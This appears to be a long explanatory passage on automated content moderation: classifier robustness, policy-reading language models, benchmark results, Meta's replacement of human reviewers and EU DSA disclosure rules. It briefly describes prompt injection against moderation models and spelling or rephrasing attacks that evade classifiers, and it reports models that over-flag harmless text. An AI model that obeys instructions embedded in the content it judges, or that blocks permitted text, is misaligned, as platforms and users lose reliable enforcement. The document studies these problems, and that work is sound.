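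The proof holds however clever the attacker is, but the filter has to run the classifier 1,000 times per message. Each run uses only a fifth of the words, which lowers the classifier's accuracy on ordinary text. Keeping more words would make each vote more accurate but shrink the guarantee. Chai and colleagues also criticise such methods for treating every word as equally likely to be altered, when attackers target the words that matter most.

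The guarantee also covers only the kind of change assumed in the proof, which here is word replacement. SAFER, in the table above, uses random synonyms to give a similar guarantee against synonym replacement. It reduced the success rate of the word-level attack from 58% to 47%. The program that rewrote whole phrases and sentences succeeded 45% of the time against SAFER, about the same as its 44% against BERT with no defence.

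## Language models that read the moderation policy

Some newer moderation systems use a policy-conditioned model, which is a language model that takes a platform's written rules as input together with each post. The platform can change what the model enforces by editing the text of the rules. A conventional classifier learns only from posts that reviewers labelled under the rules, so when a rule changes, developers have to label new examples and retrain the classifier.

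*AdaGuard* (2026), which trains such models to check the behaviour of AI agents, defines a policy as a list of rules in ordinary language, each paired with a label. A label such as "R3" can stand for spam on one site and threats on another, so the model has to use the policy it is given to interpret the label.

### One post, two kinds of classifier

Suppose a player on a gaming forum writes, "Camp my base again and I'll kill you."

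A classifier with fixed categories would probably give this post high scores for threats and violence. The forum could raise its threshold, but then it would also miss some threats against people outside the game. To teach a classifier the difference, the forum would have to label a large number of its own posts.

With a policy-conditioned model, the process goes like this:

1. The forum writes its rules, for example "R1: No threats of harm outside the game. R2: Threats about what will happen in a match are allowed."
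2. A program puts the rules and the post into one prompt. OpenAI's format for its gpt-oss-safeguard model, which *CourtGuard* (2026) follows, has separate places for the developer's policy and the content to judge.
3. The model reasons that camping a base is a tactic in the game, so the threat is about a match.
4. It returns "no violation".

If the same company also runs a game for young children, it can replace R2 there with a ban on all violent language, and the model should then flag the post. Either answer could be wrong. If the other player's home address appeared two messages earlier, the threat may be real, but the model can only take that into account if the program gives it those messages.

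A platform that wants to set a threshold also needs a score. Many of these models answer "safe" or "unsafe", and a program can get a score by converting the raw outputs for the two words into probabilities. Raw outputs of 2 for "unsafe" and 0.5 for "safe" give a score of about 82%.

### From fixed categories to any written policy

OpenAI's moderation model, Meta's Llama Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard differ in how much of the policy the user can change.

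| Model | Takes in | Rules | Returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| omni-moderation | Text and images | 13 fixed categories | An overall flag, plus a yes or no and a score for each category |
| Llama Guard 4 | A conversation, images and a list of categories | A standard list, which developers can edit | "Safe" or "unsafe", with the categories violated |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | Text and a written policy | Whatever the developer writes | A decision and the reasoning behind it |

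OpenAI launched omni-moderation in September 2024 and built it on GPT-4o, a large language model, according to OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024). But users can't change its categories. *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (OpenAI, 2026) still describes the September 2024 version, whose average precision on text ranges from 0.950 for sexual content to 0.637 for threatening harassment.

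An earlier version of OpenAI's model had the same problem with identity terms as Perspective, and OpenAI addressed it similarly. Its researchers filled templates such as "[subject] is selfish" with either a group of people, which made the sentence hateful, or an object such as "black blanket", which made it harmless. Adding 69,000 of these examples raised average precision on hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551. The model still shares another of Perspective's problems, since OpenAI plans to keep upgrading it and warns that policies based on its scores may need recalibration.

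Llama Guard, first released in 2023, is a language model that Meta trained to check what people type into chatbots and what the chatbots answer. According to Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, the model uses one prompt for users' messages and another for the chatbot's replies, and each contains the list of unsafe categories and the conversation. The latest version appears to be Llama Guard 4, which NVIDIA describes as having 12 billion parameters and also accepting images. Microsoft's *Llama Guard 3 8B* explains that Llama Guard 3's score is the probability of the first word in its answer.

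Developers can put their own categories into Llama Guard's prompt. But *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) points out that Meta trained and tested the models on the same lists, at first with 6 categories and later with 13. Good results on those lists don't show how well the models would follow a different one.

OpenAI trained gpt-oss-safeguard specifically to follow policies it didn't see in training. In October 2025, the company released two versions that anyone can download, with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters. It doesn't appear to have replaced them since. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes the model as a public version of an internal tool, Safety Reasoner, which the company trained by rewarding it for matching experts' judgments.

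In OpenAI's internal test, each model received several policies at once and got credit for a text only if it was right about every policy. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard did this for 46.3% of texts, Safety Reasoner for 52.2% and GPT-5 for 43.2%, according to OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025). A model's accuracy on individual policies can be much higher than these figures. If there were five policies and a model was right about each one 86% of the time, independently, it would get all five right only 47% of the time. OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies, so the accuracy on a single policy is unknown.

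The written reasoning appeals to platforms that have to explain their decisions, but it isn't fully reliable. OpenAI warns that the reasoning can contain invented material, including rules that don't match the policy the model received.

### False alarms and missed harm in Safety-Flag

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) compared six general-purpose language models and four guards (models trained for moderation, such as Llama Guard) on about 1,400 texts from seven existing benchmarks. About half the texts in each benchmark were harmful. The table shows the results for the general-purpose models and two of OpenAI's smaller models, which Hu included for reference.

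| Model | Accuracy | Harmless texts flagged | Harmful texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 86.4% | 18.6% | 8.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 85.6% | 9.7% | 19.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 84.7% | 5.7% | 24.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 82.7% | 27.2% | 7.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.5% | 15.1% | 26.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 74.5% | 40.3% | 10.2% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 67.8% | 9.8% | 54.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.6% | 84.8% | 7.7% |

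Llama-3.1-8B flagged almost everything, including a sentence about how hard and freeing it was to come out to one's parents. OLMo-2-7B did not flag a statement that disabled children should not be allowed in public schools. The statement contains no slurs or swear words.

To choose between models, Hu combines the two errors into a cost,

R = (1 − π) × (false alarm rate) + π × λ × (miss rate),

where π is the prevalence of harmful texts and λ is how many false alarms one miss is worth. At a prevalence of 5% and with equal weights, OLMo costs 0.12 and Qwen2.5-32B costs 0.18, so the model that misses more than half of all harm comes out ahead. But by the same formula a program that never flags anything costs only 0.05. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, Qwen costs 0.22, OLMo 0.36 and doing nothing 0.50. These false alarm rates are probably too high for ordinary posts, since some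 of the harmless texts were written to look dangerous.

All six general-purpose models were overconfident. The temperatures needed to correct their scores ranged from 2.7 to 9.0. At a temperature of 9, a stated confidence of 99% becomes about 62%. This correction makes thresholds meaningful but doesn't change any decision at the original cut-off, so it can't help a model that flags too much. Human review helped some models far more than others. When reviewers took the half of the texts the model was least confident about, the error rate on the rest fell from 13.6% to 4.4% for Qwen2.5-32B, but OLMo still got 24.7% of the rest wrong.

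The four guards raised fewer false alarms than the general models' average of 32.9%, which would be about 22% without Llama-3.1-8B. The guards were weak at detecting harm outside the categories they had learned. Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of harmful texts, and ShieldGemma, whose policy covers only four types of harm, missed 50.2%.

In a check of four models on three benchmarks, swapping the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag" in the prompt changed the main type of error in 4 of 12 cases, all involving Gemma or OLMo. *Safety-Flag* used the same general instruction for every text, so it doesn't test how well a model follows a particular site's rules.

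### Do the models apply the rule they receive?

A model may get the right answer by recognising that a post is generally unpleasant, without applying the rule. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (Zhang, Peng and Loftin, 2026) tested this by judging the same text under three separate rules: one against offensive wording, one against harmful intent and one against usable instructions for causing harm.

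Existing datasets have no separate labels for these rules, so the researchers made some with a method they call DECO. GPT-4.1 scored each text from 0 to 10 on six features, and fixed formulas turned the scores into labels. A text broke the intent rule, for instance, if

f₂ > 3, f₃ > 3 and f₃ − f₆ > 2,

where f₂ measures how far the text concerns harm, f₃ how far the author approves of it and f₆ how neutral or critical the author is. A post that quotes hate to condemn it might score 8, 1 and 9, and would be safe under this rule.

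Four language models matched the datasets' original labels 64–94% of the time. When tested on individual rules, they were much worse at finding some kinds of violation. GPT-5.2 found 94% of the offensive wording in a set of news-site comments but only 33% of the harmful intent.

Texts that break only one of the two rules are the most revealing. "How do I kill a person and get away with it?" shows harmful intent but contains no instructions, yet Llama-3.1-70B labelled it unsafe under both rules. Across the four datasets, the models answered correctly under both the intent rule and the instruction rule for only 6–53% of such texts. Random guessing would score 25%, and a model that always gave the same answer under both rules would score 0%. On ToxicChat, a set of questions put to a chatbot, all four models did worse than random guessing.

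The labels could account for some of this. Five people checked 200 texts, and their majority view matched DECO's label 82% of the time for wording, 84% for intent and 98% for instructions. Confusion between the two rules can't be Gemini 2.5 Pro's only problem on ToxicChat, because it got both answers right for only 24% of the texts on which the rules agreed.

Dong, She and colleagues (2026), in *GMP*, tested over 20 models on two other difficulties. In the first test, most of the harmful texts broke several rules, and the models had to name every violation. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an F1 of 0.79 with all violations pooled, but an average F1 of 0.54 across categories. It was good at identifying common violations such as insults and poor at identifying rare ones such as discrimination against disabled people. Such omissions matter little to a platform that removes a post for any violation, but a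 platform that sends different violations to different teams may send a post to the wrong team.

In the second test, the same 2,000 texts came with rules for four different settings, and anything the rules didn't forbid was allowed. The rules for comments on an esports livestream permitted most insults, while the rules for shopping reviews banned all of them. GPT-4.1's precision was 0.72 on the shopping rules and 0.51 on the esports rules. Dong, She and colleagues conclude that models react to words that sound toxic even when the rules allow them. That is plausible, but the esports rules also forbid much less, so fewer texts violate them, which would lower precision by itself.

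Three language models supplied most of the labels in GMP, and people decided only when all three disagreed. Two of the three, DeepSeek-v3.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, were also among the models tested, which may have inflated their scores.

Reasoning at length before answering lowered DeepSeek-v3.1's pooled F1 on multiple violations from 0.83 to 0.68 and raised its average response time from about 10 to 70 seconds. The researchers call such reasoning counterproductive for applying rules, but it raised DeepSeek's F1 on the changing rules from 0.60 to 0.65.

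Some platforms want a stricter or looser version of one rule. In *FlexGuard*, Ding, Li and colleagues (2026) had people rate texts on five levels of severity and tested moderation models at three levels of strictness. Qwen3Guard's F1 on users' prompts fell by 19.2% from the strictest level to the loosest, and GPT-5's F1 was over 8% lower at its worst level than at its best. Here too, prevalence explains part of the drop, since half of the texts were violations under the strict standard and a quarter under the loose one. The F1 of a model with 85% recall and a 10% false positive rate under both standards would fall from 0.87 to 0.79.

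The FlexGuard model gives each text a severity score from 0 to 100, and a platform can flag everything above 20, 40 or 60 depending on how strict its rules are. The model therefore doesn't have to interpret a reworded rule, but this approach only works if the new rule covers the same kind of harm as the old one.

None of these tests covers the strongest models of late 2026, which may follow rules better.

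Policy-conditioned models also give people a new way to evade moderation, because a post can contain instructions to the model. *AdaGuard* places the policy in the trusted part of the prompt and the material to judge in a part marked as untrusted. This separation doesn't always work. In one of OpenAI's tests, the trusted part contained an instruction not to write "access granted" unless a secret condition was met, and a user tried to make the model write it anyway. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model resisted 72.8% of the time and the smaller one 51.2%, both less often than the general models OpenAI had built them from. The test used ordinary chat, so the rates could differ with a moderation prompt.

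### Past decisions as well as written rules

Human moderators learn what a rule means partly from earlier cases. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, 2026) tests whether models can do this too. It uses two models, Jev and Laya, that read ordinary language but return a choice from a list, a probability or a score instead of a written answer that needs interpreting.

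One of their five benchmarks consists of pairs of Reddit comments from the same discussion. In each pair, one comment broke a community rule. The models had to name the broken rule or answer that there was none. In some runs, they also received the five most similar comments from past cases, with the moderators' decisions. The table shows results for 5,658 comments, along with published results for GPT-5.2, which saw each comment without the surrounding discussion.

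| System | Correct answers | Violations matched to the right rule | Permitted comments cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "no rules broken" | 50.0% | 0% | 100% |
| Laya, rules only | 35.8% | 3.9% | 67.7% |
| Laya, rules and past decisions | 37.1% | 6.3% | 67.9% |
| Jev, rules only | 48.4% | 35.3% | 61.4% |
| Jev, rules and past decisions | 53.6% | 43.9% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 55.0% | 40.9% | 69.2% |

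Given only the rules, Jev did slightly worse than a program that clears everything. Adding past decisions raised its score by 5 points here, by 12 in the six largest communities and by 22 on a test of Facebook's 41-part hate speech policy. Laya gained much less. On the Facebook test with only the rules, Laya flagged every violation but gave the correct answer for 6.2% of the texts.

These results suggest that a rule's text often leaves out what its moderators have in mind. Past decisions can supply some of what is missing, but they can also pass on old mistakes and inconsistencies. Relying on them loses part of the advantage of reading the policy, because a platform has no past decisions for a rule it has just written.

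Jev's confidence was more useful for broad categories of harm than for local rules. Its confidence was at least 0.8 for 71.9% of the Bluesky posts labelled safe or unsafe, and it classified 94.3% of those posts correctly. For the Reddit comments in the table, its confidence was at least 0.8 for 41.0%, and it classified 67.6% of those comments correctly.

### Small fine-tuned models and large general ones

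A small fine-tuned model is a strong choice for enforcing a fixed rule with plenty of labelled examples. OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. *SLM-Mod* (Zhan, Goyal and colleagues, 2025), cited by Dong, She and colleagues, found that small language models did better than large ones at moderating Reddit. A model fine-tuned on a community's past decisions can learn habits that the community's written rules don't mention, which is consistent with Jev's gains from precedents.

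Specialist vocabulary is another reason to fine-tune. In finance, a "haircut" is a cut in the value assigned to an asset, so someone asking how to hide large haircuts may be seeking help with fraud. In *ExpGuard*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a guard on specialist material from finance, medicine and law. On a test that experts in those fields labelled, it beat the general guard WildGuard by up to 8.9% on users' prompts and 15.3% on chatbots' answers.

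Small models are also fast and cheap. Perspective answered in about 200 milliseconds, while DeepSeek took 10 seconds without extended reasoning. Medium-sized language models can perform nearly as well as larger ones. In GMP's test of changing rules, Gemma-3-27B had an average F1 of 0.58, compared with DeepSeek's 0.60, and cost much less than the most expensive models.

Large models are most useful where a platform lacks labelled examples. A product-review site could write a policy on fake reviews and start using gpt-oss-safeguard the same day. It could then test the policy on a few hundred labelled posts and reword any part the model misapplies. This takes far fewer labels than training a classifier.

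Large models can also read the surrounding conversation, though the benefit so far looks modest. On the Reddit benchmark, giving GPT-5.2 the full context raised its accuracy from 55.0% to at most 57.7%. Half of the benchmark's comments were permitted, so even the better result is not far above the 50% that approving every comment would achieve.

Language coverage is harder to judge. OpenAI says omni-moderation is more accurate than its predecessor in forty languages. For gpt-oss-safeguard, it reports only results on translated exam questions, where the larger model at its highest reasoning setting scored about 80–85% in most languages and 60% in Yoruba. OpenAI notes that this test doesn't directly measure classification, though a model that does poorly on exam questions in Yoruba will probably also do poorly at identifying abusive posts in Yoruba.

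### A cheap screen before an expensive reader

Many platforms don't have to choose. They can run a small classifier on everything and send only suspicious posts to a large model.

Suppose a site receives a million posts, 10,000 of which break a rule. The small classifier has a low threshold, so it catches 98% of violations but also flags 5% of permitted posts. It sends the large model 9,800 violations and 49,500 permitted posts. If the large model judges 90% of each group correctly, the site acts on 8,820 violations and 4,950 permitted posts. Precision rises from 17% after the first step to 64% after the second, and the large model reads only 6% of the posts. At the prices Valdes Gonzalez measured for short phrases, both steps together would cost about $17, compared with $192 for running the cheapest language model on every post. Including a long policy in every prompt would raise the language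 model's share of the cost.

The large model can't recover the 200 violations that the first step missed. A person trying to evade the system therefore only has to get past the small classifier, perhaps with altered spelling that the large model would have recognized. The first step can also cancel out the benefit of a new written rule, because few of the banned posts will reach the large model if the small classifier hasn't been trained to detect them.

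OpenAI partly avoids this by screening for subject matter. For biology and self-harm, its small classifiers pick out content on the topic, and Safety Reasoner then checks it against the detailed policy. OpenAI can change what it permits in biology without retraining the classifiers, because the topic stays the same. In some cases, the user receives the answer while Safety Reasoner is still running in the background, and OpenAI can step in afterwards if the check finds a problem. OpenAI can then block the user if necessary, but it can't withhold dangerous information the user has already received.

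### Classifiers that guard AI services

Companies that run chatbots now use these classifiers on their own products, checking both what users ask and what the models answer. OpenAI lets developers request, in a single call, a reply from one of its models and moderation scores for both the user's message and the reply. If the reply appears on the screen as the model writes it, the scores arrive only once it is complete, when the user may already have read it. A refusal can also trigger a flag if it mentions the harmful subject, so OpenAI advises developers not to block content automatically based on the scores.

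Safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of total computing power in some of OpenAI's launches. The company often starts with strict policies and adjusts them as it learns how people use a new model. Safety Reasoner checks the output of OpenAI's image generator and its video model Sora 2 step by step, and blocks unsafe material during generation. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, lists blocking safeguards and monitoring among the company's main protections.

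In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve.

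## Meta's move from human reviewers to language models

Meta is handing much of its human reviewers' work on Facebook and Instagram to language models. It says the models make fewer mistakes than people do, but it hasn't published enough for anyone outside the company to check.

### Fewer automatic removals in 2025

For years, Meta used conventional classifiers to find spam and abuse, and paid companies such as Accenture to supply human reviewers, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). The automated systems covered about 80 languages. They sometimes struggled with satire and changes in everyday language, according to heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026).

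In January 2025, Meta decided to remove less content. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that its filters would stop looking for every kind of violation and focus on illegal and high-severity ones. For lesser violations, Meta would wait for a user to report the post. Meta also raised its filters' confidence thresholds for removal. Tech Policy Press' *An Advocate’s Guide to Automated Content Moderation* (2025) quotes Zuckerberg as saying that the filters would "require much higher confidence before taking down content".

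Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) says the company had halved enforcement mistakes in the United States. Three months later, its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) put the reduction at more than 75%. These figures don't show that the classifiers had improved. If a platform removes half as many posts and the same share of its removals are wrong, its mistakes also fall by half. Facebook removed far fewer posts for hateful content in early 2025, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*.

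Meta also said that the prevalence of violating content had barely changed in most areas. But Meta had rewritten its hate speech rules to allow some previously banned posts about immigrants and LGBTQ people, and posts that no longer break the rules don't count towards prevalence. For this reason, the digital rights group SMEX (2025) argued that the figures probably didn't reflect what was on the platforms.

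Language models had a limited role at this stage, with Meta using them to take posts out of the review queue when it was sure there was no violation, according to EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*. A mistake in this task can leave a harmful post up but can't remove a harmless one. WBHM's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* reports that Meta was already saying language models did better than people in some policy areas. In December 2025, Meta announced that it would switch to the new models "over the next few years", after one test where they beat both its existing automation and its reviewers at spotting accounts impersonating celebrities.

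### From announcement to replacement in 2026

On 19 March 2026, Meta (2026) announced that it would use more advanced AI systems across its apps and rely less on outside companies for reviewers. It said that its rules would stay the same and that it would deploy each system only after the system consistently outperformed current methods. People would still write the rules, evaluate the models and make the most serious decisions, such as whether to restore a disabled account or report someone to the police.

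That spring, Meta cut about 8,000 jobs, a tenth of its workforce, and moved another 7,000 employees to other work, according to The Straits Times' *Fear and anger brew inside Meta amid AI frenzy* (2026). The cuts included platform safety staff, according to *Meta’s AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia* (2026) by APC, an internet rights campaign group. APC fears the consequences will be worst in countries where Meta's moderation was already weak.

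In June, the Financial Times reported that the replacement was well under way. According to heise's summary of the report, language models had already taken over half of all requests for human review, and Meta planned to raise the share to nine in ten for some types of content by the end of the year. The plan covers only work that people used to do, which was not necessarily all of Meta's moderation.

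This is faster than "over the next few years" suggests. The newspaper's sources said the change would save billions of dollars and help fund Meta's AI spending. Meta denied that cost was the motive and cited quality instead. Some employees told the newspaper that the rollout was too fast, that the models blocked or hid harmless posts, and that Meta lacked good enough measures of their performance. Meta also rejected these criticisms.

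Meta told staff to switch from Google's Gemini to its own model, Muse Spark, for moderation, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*. The models learn from human reviewers' past decisions, including decisions on appeals, which suggests that Meta isn't relying only on models that read a written policy. Training on these decisions also makes later versions harder to keep current, because slang and scams keep changing and a company that replaces most of its reviewers gets fewer new human decisions to train on.

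### What Meta's test results leave out

In its March announcement, Meta said its AI caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams did, with an error rate more than 60% lower.

Meta doesn't say whether the AI and the reviewers checked the same posts. If they did, the reviewers must have found at most half of the violations, since the AI can't have found more than all of them. Otherwise, some of the gain may come from the AI scanning far more posts, since reviewers see only what reaches their queue. The result also doesn't show what share of the violations either of them missed. The reviewers could have found 10% and the AI 20%, or the reviewers 45% and the AI 90%.

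Meta hasn't said what it means by "rate of mistakes", or whether it counts missed violations as mistakes. Suppose reviewers correctly removed 1,000 posts and wrongly removed 200, so that about 17% of their removals were wrong. If the AI correctly removed 2,000 posts and its share of wrong removals was 60% lower, it wrongly removed about 143. If Meta instead means the share of permitted posts that the AI wrongly removed from the same pool, the number is 80. Either would be a clear improvement over the reviewers' 200.

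Meta's other examples are even harder to judge. One system found 5,000 attempts a day to steal people's login details that no review team had caught, but Meta doesn't say how many attempts there were in total. Another reduced user reports about the most impersonated celebrities by more than 80%. A third cut views of ads containing scams and other serious violations by 7%. In several of these cases, the AI combined evidence from outside a post's text, such as a login from a new place followed by a password change, so these examples don't test text classification alone.

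According to summaries of the Financial Times report, tests since March had found that the language models made 13% fewer mistakes than people on average and found 10% more violations. Because the result for solicitation was more than 60%, some other areas must have improved much less, and some may have got worse.

An average can also hide differences between languages. Suppose nine-tenths of reviewers' mistakes were in widely spoken languages, where the models made 20% fewer, and the remaining tenth were in smaller languages, where the models made 50% more. The total would be 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.87 of the original, which is also 13% fewer mistakes, but people who write in the smaller languages would be worse off.

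Meta hasn't published the test sets, their size, or a breakdown of the results by language. It also hasn't said whether the 13% and 10% figures come from Gemini or Muse Spark, and results for one model don't necessarily apply to another.

Meta says in *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) that it compares a model's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers. That is a sensible standard, and it explains how a model trained on reviewers' decisions can still beat the average reviewer. However, it measures agreement with Meta's experts, who may know some languages and cultures much better than others.

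Meta also says that the new systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online. *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, by Oversight Board chairs Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, describes this as 98% of languages, which would be a much stronger claim. The Board is a body of outside experts that reviews Meta's moderation. A person who speaks both English and Yoruba counts towards the 98% even if the system handles only English. Meta doesn't say what share of people its previous 80 or so languages reached, so the size of the improvement is unknown. Covering a language also doesn't guarantee moderating it well. Perspective officially covered German but gave German tweets scores several times too high.

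### Less than 0.1% of everything posted

Meta's best-known figure on mistakes comes from its report on the third quarter of 2025, when people produced hundreds of billions of pieces of content on Facebook and Instagram. Meta said it removed less than 1% of all that content, and that less than 0.1% of the total was removed by mistake.

For every 100 billion items, 0.1% is 100 million, so the claim allows for up to 100 million wrongful removals per 100 billion items. It also says little about how accurate the removals were, because nearly all of the items in the total are holiday photos, birthday wishes and other posts that no filter would touch. The share of all content that a platform wrongly removes is

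(share of content removed) × (1 − precision).

A platform can lower that share by removing fewer posts, even if its decisions get worse. The table shows four combinations, all at or below 0.1%.

| Share of content removed | Precision | Wrongful removals per 100 billion items | Share of all content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 100 million | 0.1% |
| 0.5% | 90% | 50 million | 0.05% |
| 0.5% | 80% | 100 million | 0.1% |
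| 0.1% | 50% | 50 million | 0.05% |

In the last row, half of all removals are wrong.

Meta also published the precision of its removals, which is the more relevant figure for someone whose post was taken down. It was more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram, and Meta said that about one removal in ten was a mistake.

The actual number of mistakes was probably well below the ceiling. Particle.news' *Meta Reports 90%+ Drop in Enforcement Mistakes*, a summary of the report, puts it at more than 36.5 million on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram for the quarter. If those counts are right, Meta wrongly removed about 53 million items, or roughly 570,000 a day. That would be less than 0.03% of 200 billion items.

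Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that the company gets its estimate by having people label a sample of the posts it acted on. Sometimes two people label the same post, and if they disagree, a third decides. The measure covers most, but not all, of Meta's enforcement.

A single precision figure for all removals mostly reflects spam, which is by far the largest category. According to Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025), Facebook acts on hundreds of millions of pieces of spam each quarter but on fewer than 10 million posts for violence and incitement. If it removed 300 million pieces of spam with 92% precision and 8 million violent posts with 60% precision, its overall precision would still be about 91%. Meta recognises the problem and measures precision separately for each type of violation before adding up the mistakes, but its headline percentages cover each platform as a whole.

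### The report on the first half of 2026

Meta has since published figures for the first half of 2026, when language models were taking over more of the work. Precision averaged around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of June. The Facebook figure is close to the "more than 90%" of the previous autumn. On Instagram, the share of removals that were wrong may have fallen from almost 13% to about 8%. Meta doesn't say how much of any improvement came from language models.

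Meta attributes one change to its use of language models "to close enforcement gaps". The prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% of views at the end of 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026. Over the same period, the prevalence of violent and graphic content rose by about 0.05 percentage points on both platforms, which Meta attributed to world events.

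The fall in nudity is encouraging, but a change in measurement can move the figure just as much. In late 2025, the same figure for Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%, which Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes to new training and procedures for the reviewers who label the samples. The report also says that Meta had started using AI to help measure prevalence and that later reports would reflect this. If similar models remove posts and label the samples, any kind of violation they don't recognise will stay on the platform and be missing from the prevalence figure. Researchers who used Perspective both to filter training data and to grade the resulting models had the same problem.

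### A bug that doubled wrongful removals

Late in 2025, a bug more than doubled false positives for what Meta calls "a very brief period". Meta hasn't said how long this lasted, which posts it affected, or whether the bug was in a classifier, a language model or some other part of the software.

A reviewer who misunderstands a rule makes mistakes only in their own queue, while a faulty program makes the same mistake on every post it handles, in every country where Meta uses it. If wrongful removals doubled from 570,000 a day for two days, Meta would wrongly remove more than a million additional posts. The quarter's total would rise by only about 2%, so a quarterly average can almost completely hide such a fault.

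Once engineers find the problem in software, they can correct it everywhere at once, while retraining thousands of reviewers takes weeks. Meta says it monitors every model continuously after deployment, and the bug lasted only a short time, which is some evidence that monitoring works for sudden changes. It would be harder to notice a model that had misclassified one dialect's slang from the day Meta installed it, because nothing would change. Replacing Gemini with Muse Spark carries a similar risk, because any new error would affect all the relevant posts at once.

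### What employees say and how Meta replies

*Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) summarises accounts from Meta employees that the Guardian published on 25 November 2026. One called the change "really a mess". Employees described "skeleton teams", some with two-thirds or half of their former staff, and one had tried to contact certain teams and found that they no longer existed. The employees said the AI systems often missed nuance, especially in languages other than English, and removed posts they should have left alone. Users also found it harder to get such mistakes corrected, and one employee said that even knowing someone at Meta was now little help in a complicated case.

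Meta denied that its moderation was failing. It said that everyone on its platforms is subject to the same rules, that claims of political bias in enforcement are baseless, and that users can appeal. It also cited its "latest tests", in which language models made 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers and found 10% more violations. The Financial Times had reported the same two figures five months earlier, in June, so either the results hadn't changed or Meta was repeating old ones.

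The two accounts don't necessarily conflict. A model can do better than people on the average post and worse on unusual ones, and employees hear about the unusual ones because those are the cases that people escalate. Employees are therefore a poor guide to how common mistakes are, but a better guide to what happens after a mistake, which Meta's averages don't measure. An appeal is less useful if the team that understood the language or the policy has gone.

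Results by language would do much to settle the matter. Meta's published precision figures stop at June and don't yet cover the months just before the Guardian's article, because Meta now reports twice a year instead of quarterly, partly to match EU deadlines. False positive volume also counts only removals, so it would miss any harmless post that Meta left up but hid from most users, as employees had alleged in June.

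Harrison Dupré also points to missed violations. Futurism, which published the article, had found AI-generated videos of child abuse that stayed on Meta's platforms after users reported them. These are individual cases, and they don't show whether people or models had reviewed the reports.

### The Oversight Board's inquiry

The Oversight Board was already studying how Meta automates its decisions. In a paper on AI and automation, the Oversight Board (2024) urged platforms to build human rights considerations into such tools early, because a system is very difficult to overhaul once it operates on a massive scale.

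Its co-chairs cautiously welcomed the March announcement. Aswad and colleagues listed possible benefits, including fewer wrongful removals, better explanations to users and less exposure of reviewers to disturbing material. They also warned that AI systems still struggle with sarcasm, humour and coded language, and may not keep up with a fast-moving crisis. They asked Meta to publish its test results, including how the models perform in different cultures and conflict zones, but Meta's later public statements have given averages instead.

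The Board has since begun looking at other companies too. In July, it said that leading AI models might be restricting free expression (Bell, *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression*, 2026). On 1 October, it opened a public consultation on language models in moderation (Oversight Board, *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation*, 2026). The Board asked how these systems compare with older classifiers and human reviewers, when they should pass a case to a person, how well they handle less widely used languages, and how outsiders could audit them.

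In one reply, CyberWell (2026), a nonprofit that works against online antisemitism, describes an AI-generated Instagram video of Hitler dancing in front of Auschwitz. Its caption is "- 6 million" followed by a juice box emoji, because "juice" sounds like "Jews". A program that read only the caption would detect just a number and a drink, so a model has to combine the pun, the number and the video to recognise the post as hateful. CyberWell also asks whether the new systems will treat accounts with large followings as strictly as other accounts.

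The Board plans to publish guidance for the whole industry. It has had early access to Meta's new system, so it can judge better than other outsiders whether the system has serious failures that the averages don't show. But Meta gave that access confidentially, so the Board may not be able to publish the error rates it has seen.

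## What EU law requires platforms to disclose about automated moderation

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to disclose how they automate moderation and how often the automation is wrong. The largest platforms published their first reports in a standard format in early 2026. Most platforms report very high accuracy, but they appear to measure different things, and one platform's figures can't all describe the same set of posts.

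### The duties in the Act

In the adopted text, which the Council of the European Union published, five Articles deal directly with automation:

- Article 14: a service's terms must describe its moderation tools, including "algorithmic decision-making, and human review".
- Article 15: at least once a year, the service must report any automated moderation, its purposes, its safeguards, and "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error".
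- Article 16: a service that uses automation to handle a user's report of illegal content must tell that user.
- Article 17: a service that removes or demotes a post, or suspends an account, must give the user a statement of reasons. This has to disclose any use of automation in finding the content or making the decision.
- Article 20: users have at least six months to complain about a decision. Qualified staff must supervise the handling of complaints, and the platform may not decide them "solely on the basis of automated means".

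Article 20 doesn't require a person to read every complaint. It doesn't specify how closely staff must supervise decisions on complaints, so a model could draft them. None of these Articles prevents a platform from fully automating the original removal. Article 17 exempts "deceptive high-volume commercial content", which covers much of what platforms remove as spam. Small companies are exempt from the duties in Articles 15 and 20.

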